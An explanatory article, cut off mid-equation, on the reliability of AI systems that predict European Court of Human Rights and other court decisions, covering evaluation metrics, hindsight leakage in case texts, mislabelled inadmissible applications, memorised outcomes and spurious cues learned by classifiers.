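# Reliability and interpretability of AI that predicts court decisions

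## How programs predict court decisions, and for whom

Legal judgment prediction uses a computer program and a written account of a case to estimate how a court will decide it. The program is usually an outcome classifier, which takes text about the case and assigns an outcome, such as "violation" or "no violation", often with a probability. Researchers build one by collecting past judgments, pairing the text of each with its outcome, and fitting a model to the pairs. Studies of English text most often use judgments from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court publishes its judgments in a free online database, and they follow a fixed structure, so a program can easily split them into sections.

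Attempts to predict court decisions go back to the middle of the last century. Kort (1957) and Nagel (1963) used coded information about cases, such as the gravity of a crime, and Lawlor (1963) expected that computers would one day predict what judges decide. According to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, a statistical model in 2004 predicted 75% of US Supreme Court cases correctly, compared with 59% for leading academics. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict that court's decisions from text alone. It covered 584 cases under three articles of the Convention. The court had found a violation in half of them, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the predictions averaged 79%.

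Later studies used larger collections of cases, including about 11,500 that Medvedeva and others assembled in 2018, according to *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021). A year later, *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) tried neural networks on a set of similar size. Aletras and colleagues had tested on a random tenth of their cases at a time. Chalkidis and colleagues made the test harder and closer to real forecasting by training on judgments up to 2013 and testing on those from 2014 to 2018. By August 2023, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) had 171 papers to review in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Since then, much of the interest has moved to large language models (LLMs), general models that answer by generating text.

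### From a judgment to a label

Under Rule 74 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), a judgment must include an account of the procedure, the facts of the case, a summary of the parties' submissions, the legal reasons and the operative provisions, where the Court announces the result. The facts section describes what happened to the applicant and what the national courts did about it, then sets out the relevant law, mostly domestic. The Court's reasoning comes later, article by article. In prediction experiments, researchers typically use the facts section as the input and the result as the label. They leave out the reasoning because it would reveal the result. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) notes that Court staff draft the facts section while the case is under way. The section's wording may therefore reflect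 some hindsight.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases, including *Tergek v. Türkiye*, decided on 29 April 2025. The applicant was in prison in Kocaeli after a conviction for membership of an armed terrorist organisation. In October 2018 his sister sent him a letter with 31 pages printed from the internet. The prison's disciplinary board withheld it because it said nobody could tell who had published the material or why, and that it might help members of the organisation communicate. The applicant answered that he had injured his ankle, that his sister was a physiotherapist, and that the pages were rehabilitation exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. A judge ruled for him, and he received the letter a year late. When the prison withheld 61 printed pages that his wife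 had sent, the courts ruled for the prison. The Turkish Constitutional Court dismissed his complaints about both letters in 2020.

All of this appears in numbered paragraphs in the facts section. Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, such sections, which averaged about 5,000 words including the relevant law. They asked it for an assessment of up to 1,000 words and a yes or no on whether the state had violated Article 10, which protects freedom of expression.

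The label comes from the court's conclusion at the end of the judgment. The Strasbourg court agreed with the Constitutional Court that loose printouts differ from published books, since printouts can contain hidden messages from outside and staff cannot reasonably check large quantities of them. It found the interference proportionate, so the label for Article 10 is "no violation". A model's answer is therefore scored as correct if it is "no" and incorrect if it is "yes", regardless of the assessment above it.

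Labels vary between studies, which makes their scores hard to compare. Chalkidis and colleagues count a case as a violation if the Court found a breach of any article. A case in which the state wins on Article 10 but loses on Article 6 therefore counts as a violation, although a lawyer who had argued only the Article 10 point would call it a defeat for the applicant. In their second, much harder task, the program must name which of 66 articles and protocols were breached.

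### Four kinds of model

The simplest kind counts words. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, describes a typical one: a vocabulary of 20,000 single words and word pairs, with a count for each that gives less weight to terms found everywhere, and a logistic regression on top. Logistic regression learns one weight per term, adds up the weighted counts and squeezes the total into a probability:

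$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the weighted count of term $i$, $w_i$ is its learned weight and $b$ is a constant. Terms with positive weights make a prediction of "violation" more likely, and those with negative weights make it less likely. Aletras and colleagues used a similar model, a linear support vector machine, on the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words. Such a model does not capture what a sentence means, but anyone can read its weights.

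Fine-tuned encoders take in more context. An encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. Developers first train it on a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding an output layer and training the whole network on labelled cases. The best-known encoder is BERT. A legal version, LEGAL-BERT, was first trained on legislation, contracts and court cases, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026). BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, but the cases on which Chalkidis and colleagues tested it averaged nearly 2,600 words. BERT did worse than a coin toss when they cut each case off at the limit, but it beat every other model they tried when they had it encode each fact paragraph separately and then combined the results.

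A generative LLM needs no labelled cases. The user describes the task in a prompt, as Raina and colleagues did, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can give reasons as well as a verdict, and a probability if the prompt asks for one. But that probability is also generated text, and *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites evidence that the confidence LLMs state often matches their accuracy poorly.

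The newest kind of program, the "decision model", spread in the autumn of 2026. Rafe and Das define it as a model that takes a description of a situation and a question with a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for every option in a single pass, without writing any text. In an example from *GLiDE* (2026), a parcel has arrived damaged, and the model gives a probability of 0.64 to refund, 0.21 to replace, 0.11 to escalate and 0.04 to ask for more information. The first decision model was Jev, a commercial product. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an index that now tracks more than 170 such models.

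*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) sets out one way to build a decision model from an ordinary LLM. The prompt labels the options A, B, C and so on, and the program reads off the score $z_k$ that the LLM gives to each letter as its next token. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "violation" scored 2.0 and "no violation" 0.5, the output would be probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. There is still little evidence on how well Jev works in law. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, compared Jev with nine language models on questions about contracts and found it the cheapest and fastest, while hosted LLMs were more accurate. Answering questions about contracts is different from predicting court decisions, however. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a finding that Jev's confidence can stay high when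 the input contains nothing relevant to the question, so a high probability does not show that the prediction is based on relevant information.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It means little without the base rate, the share of cases that have a given outcome. In the 1,000 ECtHR test cases that Saka used, the base rate of violations is 89.8%. A program that always predicts "violation", called the majority baseline, gets 898 of them right, and a model with 90% accuracy gets only two more.

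Suppose a second model does look for exceptions. It finds half of the 102 cases without a violation but wrongly marks 80 real violations as "no violation". Its accuracy is lower than the baseline's, but unlike the baseline, it could help people distinguish cases with a violation from those without one.

| | Always "violation" | Looks for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of 1,000 | 898 | 869 |
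| "No violation" cases found, out of 102 | 0 | 51 |
| F1 for "violation" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1 for "no violation" | 0 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

F1 combines precision and recall for one outcome. Precision is the share of the model's "no violation" answers that are correct, here 51 out of 131, or 39%. Recall is the share of the real "no violation" cases that the model finds, here 50%. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. A program that always predicts the common outcome gets a high F1 for that outcome, just as it gets high accuracy. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for both outcomes, is much lower because its F1 for the other outcome is zero.

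AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases, not whether its yes-or-no answers are right. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with a violation a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as does giving every case the same score. The base rate of violations does not affect AUROC. But a model can rank cases well and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

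On the test set of Chalkidis and colleagues, where 66% of cases were violations, the majority baseline, which always predicts a violation, has a macro-F1 of 39.7 out of 100. A model using word counts scored 71.8, and a BERT model that read each case paragraph by paragraph scored 82.0, so both had found patterns in the text that help predict the outcome.

It is less clear that newer LLMs outperform simple methods. Saka, who works at a legal-AI company, tested a balanced sample of 200 cases and measured an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-5.5, 0.830 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.837 for word counts. These differences are too small to be reliable in a sample of that size. A logistic regression in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which used 45 yes-or-no features of 1,000 fair-trial decisions and no text, scored 0.714. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 22 of their cases, 77% of which were violations.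 Its accuracy equaled the baseline under two prompts, and it got one more case right under a third. This test provides no evidence of an advantage, but with so few cases it would probably have missed a modest one.

### Who would use a prediction

How accurate predictions need to be depends on who acts on them. A court administrator might use them to order the queue. Aletras and colleagues suggested prioritising applications where a violation seems very likely, to cut the Court's delays. A decent ranking is enough for this, and a mistake usually means a longer wait. Mistakes are more serious when the program also chooses the procedure. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that a misclassified filing can take the wrong procedural route and affect the parties' rights.

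A judge could compare a draft decision with the prediction and look again where the two differ. Hu and colleagues list decision review among the uses already entering courts. Medvedeva and McBride think judges should not use these systems even as a check, because judging is a human responsibility. Legality aside, this use requires the most from the system, because a judge has to give reasons, and "most similar cases went this way" is not a legal reason.

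Lawyers mostly need the probability. If a client with a €100,000 claim is offered €50,000 to settle, then, ignoring costs, the client should probably accept at a 40% chance of winning, but the offer is poor at 70%. A forecast of only "win" or "lose" doesn't give the lawyer that percentage, and an error in the percentage can make the advice wrong. Medvedeva and McBride observe that lawyers rarely predict a flat win or loss, and that they add caveats, such as that the law may change or that the court may not accept the client's account of the facts.

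The litigant is in the weakest position. Before applying to Strasbourg, a person has only their own version of events and the judgments of the national courts, usually in their own language. The Court publishes a summary of the complaint only after the application passes the first stage, and only for some cases. The base rate in published judgments doesn't help much either. According to Aletras and colleagues, in 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications without a ruling on the merits and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. Nine in ten judgments find a violation, but an applicant who takes that as their own chance of success will greatly overestimate it. Hu and colleagues add that members of the public often cannot check legal advice. If a false "no violation" prediction persuades a person not to apply, the mistake is never discovered, because no court hears the case.

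Anyone thinking of relying on such a system can put four questions to its supplier:

1. Was it tested on what I will have? A lawyer with a client's statement and a draft submission needs results on documents like those, from before the decision.
2. Does it use proper grounds? A classifier keeps whatever goes with the outcome in its training cases, whether or not a court could rely on it.
3. Is its confidence right? Of the cases to which it gives 80%, about 80% should end that way, including in the kind of case at hand.
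4. Can I check its reasons? The user has to be able to see which facts the output rests on, and to have some evidence that those facts produced it.

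## Case text written after the decision, and other faults in the data

Most published scores come from programs that read the facts section of a finished judgment, but a lawyer who wants a forecast has to describe the case before the court rules. The facts section may leak information that did not exist, or was not available, before the decision.

Medvedeva and McBride looked for leakage in the 171 papers they reviewed. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for predicting a decision, and 7 of those 12 worked from text. Three more relied on private data, so outsiders could not check them. The field's most impressive scores, such as 99% accuracy for French courts and 98% for the ECtHR, come from the remaining papers.

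### Why the court's own account helps the program

Accounts of the facts change during a lawsuit. Each side adjusts its story to answer the other's, and witnesses may say something different at the hearing than they said before. If the parties disagree, the court decides whom to believe, then writes up the facts that matter under the legal rule it has chosen to apply.

Suppose an employee says her manager dismissed her for complaining about unpaid overtime, and the employer says she was always late. If the judgment records that she "was late on 14 occasions and received two written warnings", the tribunal has already believed the employer. A program that predicts the outcome from this text already has the tribunal's answer to the hardest question in the case.

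Strasbourg is one of the few courts where researchers can measure the difference. For roughly 15–20% of applications, the Court sends the government a summary of the facts with a list of questions, and publishes these "communicated cases", often years before the judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues linked communicated cases to their final results. They trained models on the early summaries and, separately, on the facts sections of the final texts. The best model, a BERT that reads a long text in parts, had an F1 of 0.92 on the final texts and 0.64 on the summaries. The two sets of texts covered the same cases, so a different base rate could not explain the gap.

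Hindsight probably explains only part of the fall. The summary gives only the applicant's version, while the final text also covers the state's, so a model given only the summary lacks information the judges will have. The type of document may also matter. Medvedeva and colleagues counted some rejected applications as "no violation", and the Court announces rejections in a decision, not a judgment. If the two kinds of document describe facts in different styles, a model could score well on the final texts just by telling decisions from judgments. For someone with a pending case, the final text doesn't exist yet, so 0.64 is the more relevant score.

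Other studies that used information from before the decision also report modest results, according to Medvedeva and McBride:

| What the program used | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries of pending ECtHR applications, 2020 study | 75% accuracy |
| The same kind of summaries, 2021 study | 65–68% accuracy |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Complaint documents | 61% accuracy |
| Lawyers' briefs | MCC of 0.48 |
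| Lower-court decisions, to predict appeals (two studies) | F1 of 0.57; MCC of 0.37 |
| Expert-coded variables on US Supreme Court cases | 70% accuracy |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The base rates differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods, but none of the methods comes near 98%.

Medvedeva and McBride recommend separate names for three tasks that researchers have called prediction. The names come from *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), by Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols. In *outcome identification*, the program finds the result in the full text of a judgment, including the part that states it. This is useful for sorting a large archive. In *outcome-based judgment categorisation*, the program reads a judgment with the result removed and works out which group the judgment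 belongs to. *Outcome forecasting* uses only material from before the decision, and it is the only one of the three that helps someone whose case is still open.

Researchers who mean to predict outcomes can end up identifying them from the text without noticing. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, some of the text that Aletras and colleagues used in 2016 included arguments by the court that referred to the outcome. The 79% accuracy in the 2016 study therefore came partly from identifying outcomes rather than predicting them. A later study that corrected the problem averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles of the Convention.

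Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, set out to use only what an Indian judge would have when a case arrives. But they extracted the facts, statutes and precedents from finished Supreme Court judgments, so the precedents were the ones the court had chosen to cite. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, reached an F1 of 0.70 on the facts alone and 0.74 with the precedents, statutes, lower-court rulings and arguments added. Both scores count as categorisation.

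### Phrases that give away the result

Most courts publish nothing like the communicated cases. Researchers in the UK, for example, can rarely get the claim forms that employees file with the Employment Tribunal or the employers' responses. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues therefore used the tribunal's judgments in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026). They tested how far models depend on giveaway phrases and whether the models still work without them.

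The researchers split 13,253 judgments into 33,158 separate claims, because a tribunal may uphold a claim for unpaid wages and dismiss one for discrimination in the same judgment. The models were given only a description of the claim in a few words and a summary of the facts of about 80 tokens. An LLM wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome. The models predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. An LLM labelled 32,030 claims for training, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. Despite the instruction to leave out the outcome, at least one of two legally trained readers found a clue to the result in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter.

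The best model counted three-word phrases. Like all but one of the standard classifiers, it did better on the claims with clues than on those without. Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, go through the 5,000 phrases in the model's vocabulary and pick out any that hinted at the result. It picked 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They ran the model with and without these phrases:

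| Condition | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| The 200 phrases hidden at test time | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries | about 51 |

A model given only 200 short phrases outperformed PhD students who specialise in employment law. It is very unlikely to have done so by legal reasoning. But hiding the phrases from the full model lowered its score by only 1.4 points, and retraining recovered about half of that loss. Most of the information in the phrases was evidently also available from other words.

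The list of phrases is not very reliable, though. On a sample of 30, a law professor and a PhD candidate agreed 73% of the time on whether a phrase was leakage, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor only 53% of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim about missing wages, so a claimant could write it on the form before any hearing. Mistakes like this make the score for the 200 phrases look worse than it is, while clues that DeepSeek missed make the retrained model look freer of leakage than it is.

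Even with phrases hidden, the text still reflects the judge's choice of facts. If the judgment mentions two written warnings because they justified the dismissal, hiding "claimant failed to" leaves the warnings in the text. This may partly explain why hiding phrases reduced performance by about a point in the UK, while switching to an earlier document reduced it by 28 in Strasbourg. Another reason, according to Watson and colleagues, is that documents from before the decision are less complete, so a model loses legitimate information along with the clues to the outcome. Neither experiment can separate these effects. To do that, researchers would need both sides' full filings, which contain the legitimate information without the hindsight.

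### Answers printed in the input

Courts publish decisions with labels such as the type of court, the form of the document and the outcome, and researchers can turn these labels into test questions with very little work. But the text of the decision often includes the label too, so the input contains the answer. For example, a decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, opens with the words "Cour de cassation".

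Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, measured the effect on decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. He first used a keyword search, without AI, that looks for the name of a possible answer in the first 1,500 characters and gives the most common answer if it finds none. The search correctly classified Dutch documents as judgments or advisory opinions 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the type of French court 84% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All 1,000 Lithuanian documents contained the answer, because the court website had added a header that named the type of case. After Ovcharov removed the header, only 58 still did.

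He then blanked out the names of the answers and put the same questions to nine LLMs again. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question. On the Dutch question, the accuracy of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, dropped from 99.8% to 52.3%, about the level of guessing, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. Both models had near-perfect scores before the blanking, so nobody could have told from those scores which one was looking the answer up.

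Most of these questions are about what kind of document the model is reading. Only one, on French decisions, is about the outcome. The models read the beginning of the facts section, without the ruling, and chose among seven outcomes. The keyword search found nothing and did no better than the majority baseline of 32%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 44%. No GPT or Gemini model was tested. The task was harder because 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly. The facts of a dispute are only limited evidence of whether a lower court made a legal error.

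### Wrong labels

Ovcharov also found that his earlier scoring program had marked several models wrong on a Czech question because they spelled the answers correctly, with accents, and its answer list left the accents out. This understated their accuracy by up to 90 points. In the French data, 165 documents carried the registry's catch-all label "other", although most were in substance ordinary judgments. Every model was marked wrong on nearly all of them.

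A more serious labelling problem arises in ECtHR data when researchers label inadmissible applications "no violation". The Court considers whether a state violated the Convention only if the application is admissible. The applicant must, for instance, have met the deadline and tried the national courts first. The Court rejects most applications as inadmissible. An application that arrives too late may describe a flagrant violation, and labelling it "no violation" trains the model to treat such facts as lawful.

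In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) audited the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019 and found that this had happened on a large scale. Only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were real non-violations. Of the rest, the Court had declared 2,612 inadmissible and 24 partly inadmissible. Namazov and colleagues trace the remaining 261 errors to keyword matching, which missed conclusions that imply a violation without using the expected words, for example by mentioning only an award for damage.

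The test set has the same fault. Of its 1,024 cases labelled as non-violations, only 382 are real non-violations. Without the inadmissible cases, violations would make up about 84% of the test set instead of 66%. BERT's macro-F1 of 82.0 on this test set therefore measures, to a large extent, how well it separates violations from rejected applications. BERT might do better or worse on cases where the judges had to decide between the applicant and the state.

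In a newer dataset, which Chalkidis and others released in 2021, 1,005 of the 1,045 "no violation" labels are correct. Namazov and colleagues also built their own dataset, which leaves out inadmissible cases and has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 of 0.77 on a balanced selection from it.

Medvedeva and colleagues, however, kept the inadmissible cases that the Court had rejected on their merits, arguing that these are simply clearer cases of "no violation". They have a point, and the right label depends on what the user wants to know. For an applicant, a rejection is a defeat whatever the reason. But a lawyer who wants to know whether certain facts amount to a violation learns nothing from a case rejected for a missed deadline. If one label covers both kinds of rejection, the user cannot tell whether the model is predicting that the application will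 fail or that the facts don't amount to a violation.

### Models that may already know the result

An LLM's training data can include the judgment it is asked to predict, news reports about it and later cases that cite it, whereas a classifier trained only on judgments up to 2013 has no information about how a 2015 case ended. The Strasbourg court decided *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the case about the prisoner's printouts, almost a year before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so the result could have been in the model's training data. Leaving the court's reasoning out of the prompt would not have prevented this.

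*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) gives an example from the United States. Joyce Hargress had appealed against the refusal of her disability benefits, and the court ruled against her on 27 February 2018. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B, another Alibaba model, to estimate her chance of winning using only information from before 29 December 2017. The model's estimate was zero, and all five facts it listed in support were about the court's decision. When a checking step made it discard those facts and try again, its estimate rose to 15%.

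This looks like memorization, but the model dated the decision to 11 January, more than six weeks too early. It may have memorized the result and got the date wrong, or it may have predicted the most likely outcome and generated the details without a source.

In another disability case in *TEMPO* (2026), *Luther v. Berryhill*, the model's account of later events looks more like invention. The cutoff was 4 June 2018, but the model cited a 29 June ruling against the claimant, an August appeal decision upholding it and an October petition to the Supreme Court. In fact the claimant won. A forecast that mentions events from after the cutoff is suspect, but the model has not necessarily had access to the real outcome.

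On average, information from after the cutoff date seems to have a small effect on forecasts of legal cases. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B on 100 US Supreme Court cases. They scored each forecast as one minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so answering 50% every time would earn 0.75. The model scored 0.815 when it was only told the cutoff date, and 0.813 when it also had to discard claims about later events. With a web search limited to earlier dates it scored 0.835, but nearly a third of the weight of its evidence came from after the cutoff, because the date filter let through pages with unreliable dates and pages edited later.

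These averages do not rule out an effect from memorized rulings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked information without removing it from the model. A model that has memorized Hargress's loss can leave the ruling out of its reasons and still give a low number because of it.

Ovcharov instead compared accuracy on decisions up to 2023 with accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Two of the models had finished training before 2025 and so could not have seen the recent decisions, yet their scores fell no more than the others'. That is evidence against memorisation. But most of his questions were about types of court and document, and remembering who won a case would not help a model answer those.

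### Cases missing from the record

Many disputes settle and never produce a judgment that a researcher could collect. Suppose 100 employees bring claims. Forty have strong cases, with a 90% chance of winning at a hearing, and sixty have weak ones, with a 30% chance. If all of them went to a hearing, 54 would win. Suppose the employers settle half of the strong cases. Of the 80 that remain, 36 win, so the tribunal's record shows a success rate of 45%, although the claimants' average chance was 54% at the start.

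A statistician who knows the true base rate can correct the overall percentage, but what the model has learned about particular facts is harder to correct. An employer who refuses to settle a claim that looks strong may have a good reason, such as a witness the claimant doesn't know about. Claims that look strong will then fail more often in the record than they would if courts decided every such claim that people bring to a lawyer. A model trained on the record will underestimate their chance of success.

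The record is also incomplete because many courts publish only some of their decisions, and studies of appeals leave out everyone who lost and did not appeal. For their new dataset, Namazov and colleagues downloaded about 390,000 items from the Strasbourg court's database. About 89,000 remained after they discarded items that had corrupted data or were not in English, and the final dataset had fewer than 17,000. Among others, they had to drop cases that the Court struck out, for instance because the parties had resolved the issue or the applicant had withdrawn.

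Using earlier documents doesn't solve this problem. The Court does not communicate cases that raise an issue it has dealt with many times. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation in Brussels, therefore warns that a forecasting system trained only on communicated cases may have limited ability to predict the Court's other decisions.

### How to run a sound test

The tester should first collect the kind of documents the intended user would have before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride accept training a model on judgments, since imperfect data may still help it learn, but not testing it on them. The tester should also check a sample of the labels against what the court actually ordered, and run a keyword search like Ovcharov's to see whether the text contains the outcome.

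The next step is to split the data by date, training the model on older cases and testing it on newer ones. With a random split, the model can learn from cases decided after the ones it has to predict, which would be impossible in real use. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses 428,000 Ukrainian decisions from three periods and tests models on periods other than the one they trained on, to see how well they carry over as the law and its language change. Claims from the same judgment should also stay on the same side of the split, as they did in the Employment Tribunal study. A split by date is not enough by itself. Chalkidis and colleagues used one, but their model still read facts sections from finished judgments.

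An LLM must also be tested on cases decided after its training data end. Developers do not always publish that cutoff date. Ovcharov could be sure that every decision from 2025 was new to the model for only two of his nine models. Web search should be off, because date filters do not reliably exclude pages that reveal the outcome.

The most convincing test is to publish forecasts for pending cases and wait. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that does this for the European Court of Human Rights and shows each forecast next to the Court's eventual decision. But a case can take years, and the model may be obsolete by then. A faster option is to use cases that the Court communicated to the government concerned long ago but decided only after the model's training ended. The training data cannot include the results of these cases, though it may include their summaries.

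Such a test will be small. In 2020 the Court decided 762 cases by judgment. If about one in ten ended with no violation found, there would be fewer than 80 such cases in a full year, and not all of them would have an early summary in English.

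## Irrelevant cues that classifiers learn from case text

A classifier trained on suitable documents with correct labels can still predict from features that have no legal bearing. Researchers call these features spurious cues, or shortcuts. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its mistakes on past cases, and any feature that correlates with the outcome helps with that, whether or not a judge could give it as a reason. If the test cases come from the same source, the feature correlates with the outcome there too, so the model still scores well.

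In real cases, it is hard to say exactly which facts a model should use, because lawyers disagree about the rule. Bench-Capon (1993) avoided this problem in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* by inventing a rule and generating cases from it.

### A benefit with a known rule

The invented benefit helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

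1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

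Twelve inputs described facts relevant to the benefit, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the 2,400 training cases qualified for the benefit. The rest were divided equally into six groups, each built to fail one condition, with the remaining facts chosen at random. Three small neural networks trained on these cases classified 2,000 new ones with 98.75% to 99.25% accuracy.

Next, Bench-Capon tried claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the three networks approved almost all of them, including the children. The largest network took some account of age and sex, but its age thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate. All three ignored the distance condition.

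The networks could score so well because a claimant who failed one condition usually failed others too. A network that checks four conditions and ignores two would reject 800 of the 1,200 claimants who don't qualify, because those 800 were built to fail one of the four. Bench-Capon estimated that each of the four conditions would also exclude, by chance, half of the claimants still left, cutting the other 400 to 200, 100, 50 and finally 25. The network would also approve all 1,200 qualifying claimants, so it would get 2,375 of 2,400 cases right, or 99%.

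Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% on claimants who failed exactly one condition. Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on such claimants. The smallest network now scored 98% on them and began to use age, although women passed at 45 and men at 50. It scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining, so that test could not distinguish a network that used age from one that ignored it.

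Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases. They also built test sets in which a single condition decided the outcome, so that a network could do well only if it had learned that condition. These are the average results of the smallest network over 50 runs:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex only | Distance only |
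|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, other facts random | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, other facts random | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, failing one condition at most | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, failing one condition at most | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. Using better-chosen cases helped a great deal, but using twenty times as much data of the original kind helped only a little. With 2,400 cases, the network that had learned the rule better scored lower on the ordinary test, so a developer who chose by accuracy on that test would have picked the network that had learned the rule less well.

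Steging and colleagues then used real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced the rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases scored 98–99% on an ordinary test. The rules require that the act can be imputed to the person, for instance because it was their fault. When only this requirement was missing, the correct output was 0 (not liable), but the largest network's output averaged 0.875, so it wrongly predicted liability in nearly all of these cases. Networks trained on all the possible cases made almost no mistakes, but no court's archive contains them all.

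Many people who apply to the court in Strasbourg evidently don't understand the conditions they must meet, or apply anyway, and the rejected applications have given classifiers an easy way to score well. Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble the harder training set, since people with no chance seldom apply, but that assumes applicants understand the conditions.

### Shortcuts in Strasbourg cases

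In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues examined the 7,100 training cases that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2019. Over a third were inadmissible applications with the label "no violation", and their texts have a different layout. In a judgment, the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer appear in a separate procedure section, which the model does not receive. In a decision on an inadmissible application, the facts section itself usually opens with a stock sentence giving these details. The two labels therefore differ in ways that have nothing to do with human rights:

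| | "Violation" | "No violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Texts containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

A version of LEGAL-BERT adapted to long texts reached a macro-F1 of 81.2 on this dataset. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score dropped to 51.2. They also found that inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could reverse a network's prediction.

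The respondent state, the government that the applicant complains about, was another cue. Applicants bring some kinds of complaint mostly against a few governments, so the state's identity correlates with the outcome. A judge is not allowed to find a violation because of which government is the respondent, or because the description of the facts is long.

Santosh and colleagues tried to train these cues out of the model:

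1. They deleted the paragraph numbers.
2. They trained very small decision trees, which predict the outcome by asking up to three questions about the words in a text. They noted the words the trees used, removed them and trained new trees, so that less obvious cues came to light.
3. A specialist in the Court's case law sorted the words into relevant and irrelevant ones. For predicting whether there was any violation, the irrelevant words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph".
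4. They retrained the network with a penalty for encoding the irrelevant words, the respondent state or the length of the text.

The penalty works by setting parts of the network against each other, which is why the method is called adversarial training. A classifier predicts the outcome from the encoder's list of numbers. The researchers added further small networks, called discriminators, which try to work out from the same list which state the case is against, how long the text is and which of the irrelevant words it contains. The discriminators train to get better at this. The encoder trains to help the classifier and hinder the discriminators:

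$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}} \; L_{\text{outcome}} - \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

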